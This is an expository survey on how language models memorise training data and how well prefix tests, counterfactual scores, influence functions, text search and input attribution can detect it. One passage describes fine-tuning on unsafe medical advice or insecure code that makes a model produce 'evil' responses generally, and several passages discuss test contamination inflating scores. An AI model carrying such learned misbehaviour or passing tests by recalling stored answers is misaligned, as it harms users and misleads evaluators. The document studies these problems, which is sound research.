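# What explanation methods can and cannot reveal about memorised training data

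## What counts as memorised data, and what an explanation of it must show

A language model has memorised something when it holds information specific to particular training examples that it could not have inferred from the rest of its data. That information might be a page of a novel, someone's email address or the answer to an exam question. Memorisation matters to lawyers because of copyright and privacy, and to people who compare models because a model can score well on a test whose answers it has stored. It also makes it harder to find out how a model arrived at an answer, because a stored solution can look identical to one the model worked out. Several kinds of explanation try to tell the two apart, including tracing an answer back to training documents and reading the model's written reasoning. Judging them requires some background on models and a fairly strict definition of memorisation.

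### Models and how they learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. After the last layer, a step called the readout turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate lists are the model's internal states, which vary with the prompt. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. They stay fixed afterwards, so they hold whatever the model keeps from its training data. The model writes a passage by adding one token at a time and running again after each. It can always choose the most probable token (greedy decoding) or pick at random according to the probabilities.

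Training happens in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next, over trillions of tokens of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists two further stages before the model learns to act as an assistant, midtraining and an extension to long documents. Supervised fine-tuning then uses prompts paired with good responses, with the same next-token objective. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning, often with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model writes an answer, an automatic check accepts or rejects the final result, and training shifts the weights towards the answers that passed. For the earlier OLMo 2, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods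 that detect training data, RLVR used questions from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two widely used collections of mathematics questions, and some prompts with checkable instructions.

The training stages leave different traces. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning push a model towards reproducing supplied text. RLVR supplies a question and a way to check the answer, so a question can recur many times without any written solution except the model's own.

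### The prefix test

A passage from a model's training data usually counts as verbatim memorised if the model, given the opening tokens, reproduces the tokens that follow exactly. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, gave OLMo 2 7B the first 64 tokens of a passage from its pretraining data and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 48. The lengths are a convention. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation, and 50 tokens for each is common elsewhere, so rates from different versions of the test are not strictly comparable.

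Some text is predictable enough that a model can reproduce it without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended, and gave the model 50 tokens of each. The model matched the next 10 tokens in 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so guessing alone would account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one match behind the second figure was in the training data after all. On this evidence, a matching 48-token continuation is a fairly safe sign of memorisation.

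The prompt must also be the beginning of the passage itself, because other prompts can make a model produce text it was never trained on. When Cooper and colleagues used a search procedure to find any short prompt that worked, they got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

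Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, are more sceptical of recitation as evidence of memorisation. In their example, a model may well complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a stock placeholder name. They count a continuation as memorised only if it is much likelier after its own prefix than after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods had labelled memorised failed this criterion. This is compatible with the near-zero guessing rate at 50 tokens, because a sequence can fail the criterion even if a model could not have guessed it. A software licence that appears in thousands of files, for example, may be likely after many prefixes and so fail, although no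 model would produce it word for word without having trained on it.

Failing the prefix test shows much less than passing it. Cooper and colleagues compared the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gives to each stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* with the probabilities it gives to a later book by the same author, which the model cannot have memorised. After the researchers removed the later book's quotations from older texts, stretches covering 68.5% of the novel scored above anything in that book. Only 12.3% of the novel would have a 95% chance of coming out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the 68.5% is in the weights in some form, but no realistic amount of ordinary prompting would reveal it.

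### How much current models recite

The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can run the test properly only on open models. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, ran it on Olmo 3 32B. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 pretraining documents and sampled ten continuations per prompt. The true next 50 tokens appeared in 1.28% of continuations. In Comma, a 7-billion-parameter open model in the same study, the rate rose with repetition, from 0.9% for sequences that occur once in the training data to 48.5% for those that occur ten times or more, though only 26 prompts fell in the second group.

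Older estimates of the memorised share of training sequences range from 0.1% to 10%, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that these are averages for specific procedures, models and datasets. The figure can depend as much on how strict a match the tester requires as on anything in the model. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found lower rates than in all earlier models it compared, but approximate matches were on average about 24 times as common as exact ones. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), which studies smaller models, accepting looser matches roughly tripled the count.

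What a model can recite also differs from what it recites in practice. Barmina and colleagues checked every output of Olmo 3 against its full pretraining corpus and counted those containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The share was 0.8% when the prompts were everyday sentences, 9.0% when they were the openings of training documents, and 41.4% when there was no prompt. The matches without a prompt were mostly coding exercises and other code. The 9.0% is far above the 1.28% of correct continuations because most of the matching text came from documents other than the one in the prompt, so anyone tracing a recited passage should expect that its source may be a different document. All these figures are for models before fine-tuning and may not apply to chat models.

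A model's size puts a rough limit on how much it can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for a model with 32 billion parameters and six trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Olmo 3, it could store only about 0.02 bits per training token, too little to keep most of its training data verbatim.

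### Counterfactual memorisation

The prefix test looks at one finished model. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined memorisation instead as a difference between models that had an example in training and models that did not:

mem(x) = average performance on x with x in training − average performance on x without x in training

They measure performance as the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. Suppose a news report is 200 tokens long. Models that trained on it predict 170 tokens correctly on average, or 0.85. Models that did not train on it predict 60 correctly, or 0.30, because ordinary English is partly predictable. The counterfactual memorisation of the report is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. If the two groups reach 0.92 and 0.88 on a templated notice, its counterfactual memorisation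 is only 0.04, although both groups predict it better than the news report.

Retraining once for every document would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. An announcement printed in capital letters had a memorisation score of 0.65, while a formulaic notice about new stock options, one of many near-copies, scored 0.04. Very hard text also scored low, because even the models trained on it could not predict it.

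This definition is cleaner, but applying it means retraining a model hundreds of times. The models had about 112 million parameters, tiny by present standards, and nobody retrains a leading model that many times to trace a paragraph. The definition can also disagree with the prefix test in both directions. A licence text with thousands of copies passes the prefix test easily, but the score for any single copy is close to zero because removing one leaves all the others. The invented news report scores 0.55 but would probably fail the prefix test, since a model with 85% accuracy would get 48 tokens right in a row only about once in 2,400 tries if its errors were independent.

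### Between recitation and reasoning

Recited passages are at one end of a range. At the other end are learned procedures, such as carrying digits in addition, which a model applies to numbers that never appeared together in its data. Merullo and colleagues place single facts in between, with "Paris is the capital of France" as their example. This fact resembles a recited passage because a model could not work it out by reasoning, but it also resembles something learned because a model that has it can give it in wordings that never occurred in training. The sentence and its variants are all over the web, so removing one page would change nothing. A birthday that occurs in a single biography is the same kind of fact but is much closer to the memorised end.

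Procedures also involve memory, since models learn the rules of arithmetic from training data. When Merullo and colleagues removed the weight components most associated with recitation, fact recall and arithmetic also got worse, while logical reasoning remained largely intact.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) reserve "memorisation" for near-exact retrieval that typically survives only small changes of wording, and use "comprehension" for associations that hold up under paraphrase. Real models show both. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a suite of models with known texts inserted into the training data. Models trained on several paraphrases of a made-up biography could answer new queries about its details. But models trained on questions from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, did worse on those questions in another format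 than on questions that were not in their training data.

That last case is an example of contamination, where test questions or their answers were in the tested model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues separate it from a milder problem in which the model has trained on many questions of the same type. Someone who has done 10,000 school mathematics problems may likewise solve the next by habit, without having seen it. In Wei and colleagues' models, even a single copy inserted in the training data raised accuracy on the affected questions in three standard tests, with little or no gain on other questions from the same tests.

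### Exposure, storage, use and dependence

Someone who asks whether an answer "came from the training data" may be asking whether the data was in training (exposure), whether the model holds the information (storage), whether the model drew on it for this answer (use), or whether the answer would have differed without it (dependence). The field has no agreed names for these four claims, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

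Finding a test question in the training corpus shows only that the model was exposed to it. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the finished model no longer stored texts that had appeared only in the first quarter of training. Passing a prefix test, with the guessing rate controlled for, shows that a model has stored a text, but not that it uses the stored text on other occasions. A model that can recite a textbook solution when given its first lines may still work the problem out when given only the question.

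Use and dependence are the hardest pair to distinguish. Morris and colleagues mention a training example that asks for 2<sup>100</sup> and gives the 31-digit answer. Suppose a model has stored this question and answer and has also learned to double numbers reliably. When asked for 2<sup>100</sup>, it retrieves the stored digits, so it uses the example. If it were retrained without the example, it would get the same digits by starting from 2 and doubling 99 times. The first model's answer therefore did not depend on the example, but it would still be false to say that the model calculated it.

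Conversely, the model may be able to give the second answer only because it was trained on the worked sums from which it learned to double, even though it retrieves none of them when it answers.

A claim of dependence must also specify what is removed, such as one document or every copy of it, and how. Removing the text from the training data and retraining gives the model a chance to learn something else in its place, while blocking the text's effect inside the finished model shows only what the existing model can still do.

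### Why explanations need known cases

Each of the main kinds of explanation can go wrong without anyone noticing. Training-data attribution scores training examples by their contribution to an output. It often uses influence functions, which estimate how the output would change if one example had counted slightly more or less, and it returns a ranking even when no single example mattered. Other methods identify the prompt words or model components behind a recited passage, but some words will always rank highest. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether some information, such as whether a text was in training, can be read from the model's internal states, but it may be detecting the text's topic or date instead. Circuit analysis looks for a set of components that carry out a computation together, but a set can matter for the answer without retrieving anything. Reading the reasoning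 trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, helps only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the answer. Showing the training examples a decision rests on doesn't explain why the model treated them as relevant.

An explanation that merely looks reasonable is therefore poor evidence, and the method must be tested where the truth is independently known. One way to arrange this is to plant data in the training set. Wei and colleagues inserted passages, biographies and test questions between zero and 256 times each, and trained twin models without them. They therefore know how often a model saw each item, and can measure the effect by comparing it with its twin. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, argue that studying a finished model cannot separate memorisation from the effects of architecture, data and optimisation. They planted 50 questions from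 each of five tests and trained otherwise identical models under increasing pressure to memorise. Accuracy on the planted questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and test, while accuracy on the 950 held-out questions per test stayed about level.

Searching open training data is easier, since anyone can look up whether a text was there, but it shows only whether the model was exposed to that text. Retraining the model without an example directly measures how much its output depends on that example, but this takes so much compute that it has mostly been done on small models. Neither method readily shows whether the model is using memorised data when it produces an answer. To test that, a researcher has to intervene in the model while it is producing the answer and see what changes. Even then, the result may show only that a component mattered, not that it was retrieving training data.

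## Tracing an answer to training documents with influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if the model were retrained without a given document. They need only one trained model, whereas measuring this directly for five million documents would take five million retrainings. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find out how much one observation affects a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. The method ranks training documents by their estimated effect on one answer, but the top-ranked documents are not necessarily where the answer came from.

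### How the estimate works

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is small for a piece of text when the model predicts its tokens well. In the ideal case, the trained weights are the ones with the lowest average loss over all N training documents. Now suppose one document, z, counts slightly more than the others, so that training minimises

average loss over all N documents + ε × loss on z

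Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N removes z. An influence function gives the rate at which the best weights change as ε moves slightly away from zero. Multiplying that rate by −1/N estimates how removing z would change the weights, assuming the rate stays constant over that range.

A query q is a prompt together with the answer under investigation. The gradient of its loss, g<sub>q</sub>, gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The training document z has its own gradient, g<sub>z</sub>. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a change in the weights that makes the model better at predicting z also makes it better at predicting the answer.

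The Hessian, H, accounts for the rest of the training data, which also constrains the weights and which a direct comparison of the two gradients would ignore. H is a table with a row and a column for every weight. Its entries give the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Removing z hardly shifts the weights in directions of high curvature, because even a small move there makes the model much worse at other documents, but it shifts them further in directions of low curvature.

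The formula follows from the fact that the slope is zero at a minimum. Giving z the extra weight ε adds a slope of εg<sub>z</sub> at the old weights, and the weights have to move until the total slope is zero again. A move of Δθ changes the slope by about HΔθ. So HΔθ + εg<sub>z</sub> = 0, which gives Δθ = −εH<sup>−1</sup>g<sub>z</sub>. For removal, ε is −1/N, and the loss on the query changes by about

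g<sub>q</sub> · Δθ = (1/N) × g<sub>q</sub> · H<sup>−1</sup>g<sub>z</sub>

The factor 1/N is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A positive score means that removing z would make the answer less likely.

A model with two weights shows how the inverse Hessian can change the ranking of documents. Let the query's gradient be (1, 1), document A's (2, 0) and document B's (0, 1). The dot product with the query's gradient is 2 for A and 1 for B. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, dividing by it changes A's score to 2/4 = 0.5 and B's to 1/0.5 = 2, so B now ranks first. A has the larger gradient, but it acts only on the first weight, and changing that weight would sharply raise the loss on the other documents.

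The influence score addresses only one of the four claims about training data, dependence, and only for one document at a time. It gives no direct evidence of use, because a document can score highly whether the model retrieved its contents or learned something general from it.

### What K-FAC approximates and which assumptions fail

The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute. For a model with 356 million weights, which is small by current standards, it would have about 127 quadrillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces it with an approximation small enough to store and invert. It treats the layers as independent, so each layer has its own block of curvature, and it builds each block from two much smaller tables. One table records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs. Combining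 the tables gives the correct block only if the inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, which K-FAC assumes. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have 17.6 trillion entries, while the two tables have about 18 million between them. EK-FAC, a refined version, re-estimates the amount of curvature in each direction from the data. Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC for another purpose, to choose which components of the weights to remove.

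Even with a good approximation, the derivation requires a single best setting of the weights and a training run that reached it, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Large networks usually have many equally good settings, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, when the curvature can be negative in some directions.

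The standard repair replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and adds a small constant, called damping, so that an inverse always exists. This also changes what the score means. It now estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit z slightly better or worse, with a penalty for any change in its weights or its other outputs. A model retrained from scratch is under no such penalty and may turn out quite different. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked their scores against the adjusted model rather than a retrained one. They expect the method to miss some of what happens in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

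Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared estimates with real reruns for a related family of methods. These methods follow the weights step by step through training, so they do not need to assume that training reached a minimum. The researchers left one example out of a single training step, reran the remaining steps and recorded the true change in loss. They then calculated the rank correlation between true and estimated effects, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.48 when the formula assumed a simpler training algorithm than the one actually used, and between 0.73 and 0.84 when the formula matched. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the matched formula reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. The error also grew with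 the number of training steps after the example, which is discouraging for pretraining, where almost the whole run comes after an early document.

### One copy and two hundred copies

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one document can mislead when the text has duplicates. The simplest kind of language model only counts. It calculates the probability of a word after a given context by dividing the number of times the word followed that context in the training data by the number of times the context occurred. If a context appeared 200 times, always followed by the same word, the model gives that word a probability of 200/200, or 1. Deleting one copy changes this to 199/199, which is still 1. Each copy therefore has an effect of exactly zero, but deleting all 200 leaves the model with no prediction for that context. Deleting the only copy of a passage that occurs once also leaves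 the model with no prediction.

Real models do not give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so a smoothed version of the counting model is closer to them. It adds one imaginary occurrence of every context, divided evenly among the 50,000 words in the vocabulary as possible next words. With n real copies, the probability of the right word is (n + 1/50,000) / (n + 1).

| Copies in training | Probability with all copies | After deleting one copy | After deleting every copy |
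|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.5025% | 99.5000% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 50.001% | 0.002% | 0.002% |

On the logarithmic scale that influence scores use, deleting one of the 200 copies causes a drop of 0.000025, and deleting all of them causes a drop of 10.8. The 200 individual drops add up to only 0.005, so nobody could work out the group's effect from the individual scores.

For the passage with one copy, the true effect of deletion is 10.1. An influence function would estimate 0.5, because it extends the current slope in a straight line, while the real curve drops steeply near zero. It would still score the unique passage about 20,000 times as high as any one of the 200 copies. Models reproduce text much more often when it is repeated in training, so copies of the passages a model has memorised most firmly can receive the lowest scores.

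### From famous quotations to arithmetic

Before 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion. They used EK-FAC and calculated each training document's gradient once per batch of dozens of queries. In most experiments they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, only a fraction of the pretraining data.

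Grosse and colleagues tested the method on six famous passages that the model could complete. In every case, the top-ranked sequences contained the passage, but the scores varied widely. For three sentences of the Gettysburg Address, the best match scored 0.452, which means that one more copy would make the completion about 1.6 times as likely. For the end of Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, the best match scored 0.009. Length probably accounts for part of the difference, since a score covers the whole completion and Tolstoy's is only nine words long. Duplication may account for more of it, but they did not test this. The model had memorised both passages, but the contents of the top-ranked documents were better evidence of this than the size of the scores, since 0.009 alone would not have suggested memorisation.

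"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found no clear copying in ordinary responses from an AI assistant, and no case in which one training sequence dominated the influence. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The paper concluded that typical responses were unlikely to be direct copies, though the model might have memorised text in subtler ways. The spread of influence supports this conclusion only weakly, because heavily duplicated text would also spread influence across many sequences. The researchers' reading of the top-ranked documents supports it more strongly.

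A document can state a fact and still score very low. "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" tested made-up training sentences about an invented country, measuring how much each one influenced the completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the name "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that mentioned the office before the name scored high. The reverse order, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", scored much lower. Removing the words about the presidency from that sentence made no further difference, so the remaining score came from the name alone. Someone looking for the source of a fact could therefore miss a document that states it in the reverse order.

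In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines and linear equations. Ranking the whole training corpus for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of five million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens). They scored each document's influence on the model's written working as well as its final answer.

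The 500 highest-ranked documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, they contained the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. But for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a search of part of the sample found the result of at least one step in documents ranked below the top 500.

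The documents that ranked highly for mathematics questions often explained a method. Formulas or code for calculating a slope were in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document's score for one slope question also tended to predict its score for another with different numbers, whereas scores for different factual questions were mostly unrelated. To test whether similar wording explained this correlation, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked alike but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the original correlation still seemed to come from the way the working was laid out.

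From this they inferred that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving stored solutions. They acknowledged that the decisive documents might instead be so rare that the sample missed them, but considered this unlikely for sums with small numbers, which seems right.

Duplication is a more serious difficulty. "7 − 4 = 3" must occur in a huge number of documents. If a model had stored it, each copy would have a tiny effect and could easily rank below a page about how to handle brackets. Duplication cannot be the whole explanation, because the analysis did find answers to factual questions, and common facts such as the height of Mount Everest also have many copies. But small sums are probably more common than any of those facts. The analysis also left out the supervised fine-tuning data, so it could not have detected a worked solution learned at that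 stage. The results are good evidence that documents about methods contribute to mathematical answers, but weaker evidence that the model retrieved nothing. Ruis and colleagues say that models can retrieve answers in other cases, for example when contaminated data appears often enough.

### Removing the data and retraining

These studies judged a ranking largely by whether its top documents looked relevant. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (IT University of Copenhagen, November 2026) set up a test with a known answer. They chose a property, such as a point of grammar, and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. If the full model got a test item right and the other model got it wrong, they attributed the correct answer to the removed sentences. Finally, they checked whether influence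 scores for the full model ranked those sentences at the top.

The models were small and used the GPT-2 design. They had 125 million parameters for training sets of 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens, and 356 million for larger sets of up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared three methods, GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC, which treat the Hessian differently. GradSim leaves it out and compares the gradients directly, while TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients of the training sentences and queries. To focus on the property itself, the researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect counterpart.

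The table gives the results for grammar in the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show what share of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. They do not show how much of the removed set the method found.

| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy with and without the removed data | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with words of quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% / 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
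| Words that need a negation or question | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% / 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% / 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% / 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns, but its success ranged from 30% to 86%. Many of the other sentences it ranked highly were related to the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The correct hits were rather literal, with 79% to 99% of them, depending on the pattern, containing the same key word or phrase as the test sentence.

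Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues took facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" from a standard test and kept those whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact the full model knew, they removed every training sentence that named both entities, and those that named only one if that entity was not too common. With TrackStar, the best method for facts, at most 35% of the top ten results were sentences naming both entities in the main corpus, and at most 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia.

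For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences found with K-FAC named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%, and most of them named a correct entity. The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight when the text is very short.

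An influence ranking can correctly include a sentence that mentions Paris but not France. If a model answers "Paris" partly because the name is common in its training data, any sentence about Paris makes that answer a little more likely. But the ranking can still be useless to someone who wants to know where the model learned that Paris is the capital of France.

The test itself may also partly explain the weak result for facts. The full Wikipedia model knew 659 of the facts that the corpus supported. The model trained without the supporting data still knew 398 of these and lost 261, but it also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw, for instance, made it easier for the model to pick "Prague" over other cities as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance is another likely cause, because they trained only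 one pair of models for each condition and each model saw its data in a different order. If chance caused some of the gains, it presumably caused some of the losses too, and an influence score could not trace those losses to the removed sentences. The "there are" pattern had almost none of this noise, with 69 test items lost and one gained, and it also had the highest success rate.

The experiment does not address the problem of duplicates. The researchers deleted repeated sentences before training on the main corpus because duplicates make attribution unreliable. Their results therefore reflect relatively favourable conditions, and would probably be worse for a web corpus with many duplicates.

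### Word matching and exact text search

Sindlinger and colleagues also ran BM25, a standard search formula that uses no information about the model. It ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, against 30% for K-FAC, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had picked the sentences to remove by looking for those pronouns, and the difference between "himself" and "herself" leaves BM25 only one word to match. It equalled the best influence method on word order after "which" and did worse on the remaining patterns and on facts.

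The researchers acknowledge that the comparison on facts was unfair to BM25. Subtracting its score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France" cancels everything except the country names, so BM25 searches for France alone. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked documents by the correct sentence only. In two earlier studies they cite, it did better than influence-based methods at finding documents that support a fact. Someone who only wants a training document that states a fact may do better with a search engine than with influence functions.

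Exact text search is stricter than BM25. The Allen Institute for AI released one such tool, OLMoTrace, in 2025. It finds long stretches of a response from one of the institute's open models that occur word for word in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds, whereas Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues could only score samples of the training data. A match shows that the model was trained on the text, but not that the text affected the response, and the search misses sources that the model paraphrased.

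In the counting example, exact search would find all 200 copies of the repeated passage as easily as the unique one. It could not show what deleting a copy would do, but it would give the number of copies. Without that number, the copies' near-zero influence scores are easy to misread.

### Whether the methods agree

A ranking would be easier to trust if several methods independently picked out the same documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents in each case. Across models, rankings agreed moderately within a family and very little between families.

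Another test measured how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family of methods. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and text embeddings. The test can also overstate agreement, because it fits a separate rule for each query and that rule may run in reverse, so two methods that rank documents in opposite orders would pass easily. This may be why plain gradient methods and the version with a Hessian did well on the test even though the correlation between their full rankings was negligible.

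Rankings also depend on how the method is implemented. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying K-FAC on 16 query pairs. Two produced nearly identical rankings, with correlations of 0.90 or more. The third, which follows the approach of Grosse and colleagues, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others. Yet its success rate at placing removed sentences in the top ten was at most six percentage points below the best. So the implementations seem to put fairly similar kinds of documents near the top of the list, but they differ in where they rank any particular document.

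One proposed use of tracing answers to training documents is paying authors whose work contributed to an answer. Schoenegger and Roth warn, however, that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Publishing the top-ranked documents as proof can also disclose private training records.

### Scoring groups and concepts

Defenders of attribution can reply that a single document and a single answer are the wrong things to score, and the evidence for groups is better. In most of the combinations that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, the removed sentences had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus, even where few of them reached the top ten. They also describe a parallel study of 15 points of grammar by Dai and colleagues (2026), in which removing the most influential sentences, other than those with the pattern itself, lowered accuracy more than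 removing the same number at random. Ruis and colleagues found a similar result when they removed influential examples from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and retrained it.

These results support using influence scores to choose a group for removal, but not adding up the scores to estimate the group's effect. In the counting example, the scores add up to 0.005, while the actual effect is 10.8. For duplicated text, a sounder procedure would be to find all the copies by text search, remove them together and retrain. This measures the dependence on that text directly, but it requires the retraining that influence functions were meant to avoid.

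In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) change the query instead. They argue that scoring documents against one particular answer favours those with similar wording, when the user may care about a broader behaviour such as flattery. They replace the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of a concept's strength in the model's internal states, where a concept is a direction identified by a probe or similar tool. The rest of the formula stays the same.

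Kowal and colleagues tested their concept-based score on fine-tuning data in which half the examples were bad in some narrow way, such as unsafe medical advice or insecure code. Training on such data can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had another model rate how "evil" its responses were. For Qwen2.5-7B, the concept-based score worked best on all four datasets, although the researchers describe its overall performance as comparable to that of ordinary influence functions. A much simpler version, which measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of about 20 minutes and performed nearly as well in many settings.

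This is a sensible way to handle the problem of similar wording, but it is less useful for memorised text, where the investigator wants to trace the exact wording. Kowal and colleagues worked with fine-tuning data and broad traits, and their method needs a direction in the model that represents whatever is being investigated. There is such a direction for "evil", but probably not for the next 50 tokens of a particular novel.

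## Finding the prompt words and model components behind a recited passage

Researchers use influence functions and text search to look for the training documents behind an answer. They use input attribution and activation patching to study the finished model while it recites a passage. Input attribution scores each word of the prompt by how much the recitation depends on it, and activation patching does the same for the model's internal states. Both can give direct evidence of these dependencies, but they are worse at showing where the model stores the passage, and they cannot identify the document it came from.

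### Scoring the prompt words

The simplest form of input attribution replaces one prompt word at a time. Suppose a model gives a memorised continuation a probability of 0.90. Replacing "email" lowers this to 0.02, replacing "Washington" lowers it to 0.60, and replacing "valid" lowers it to 0.88. The drops are 0.88, 0.30 and 0.02, so "email" ranks first.

Replacing cues one at a time goes wrong when a prompt contains two cues and either would be enough to trigger the recitation. If the prompt gives both a poem's title and the poet's name, replacing only one may change nothing because the other is still there. Both then score zero, although replacing them together would stop the recitation. Duplicate documents cause the same problem for influence functions.

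Gradients take less computation because one calculation covers the whole prompt. Here the gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the numbers that represent a word, rather than with the weights. This rate can be misleading when the model is almost certain of the next token, as it often is when reciting. Suppose a single number, a, represents a word, and the probability of the memorised token is 1/(1 + e<sup>−10a</sup>). The probability is 0.99995 when the word is present (a = 1) and 0.5 when it is absent (a = 0). But the gradient at a = 1 is only about 0.0005, which suggests that removing the word would hardly matter. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over all values of a from 0 to 1 and gives the correct drop of about 0.5.

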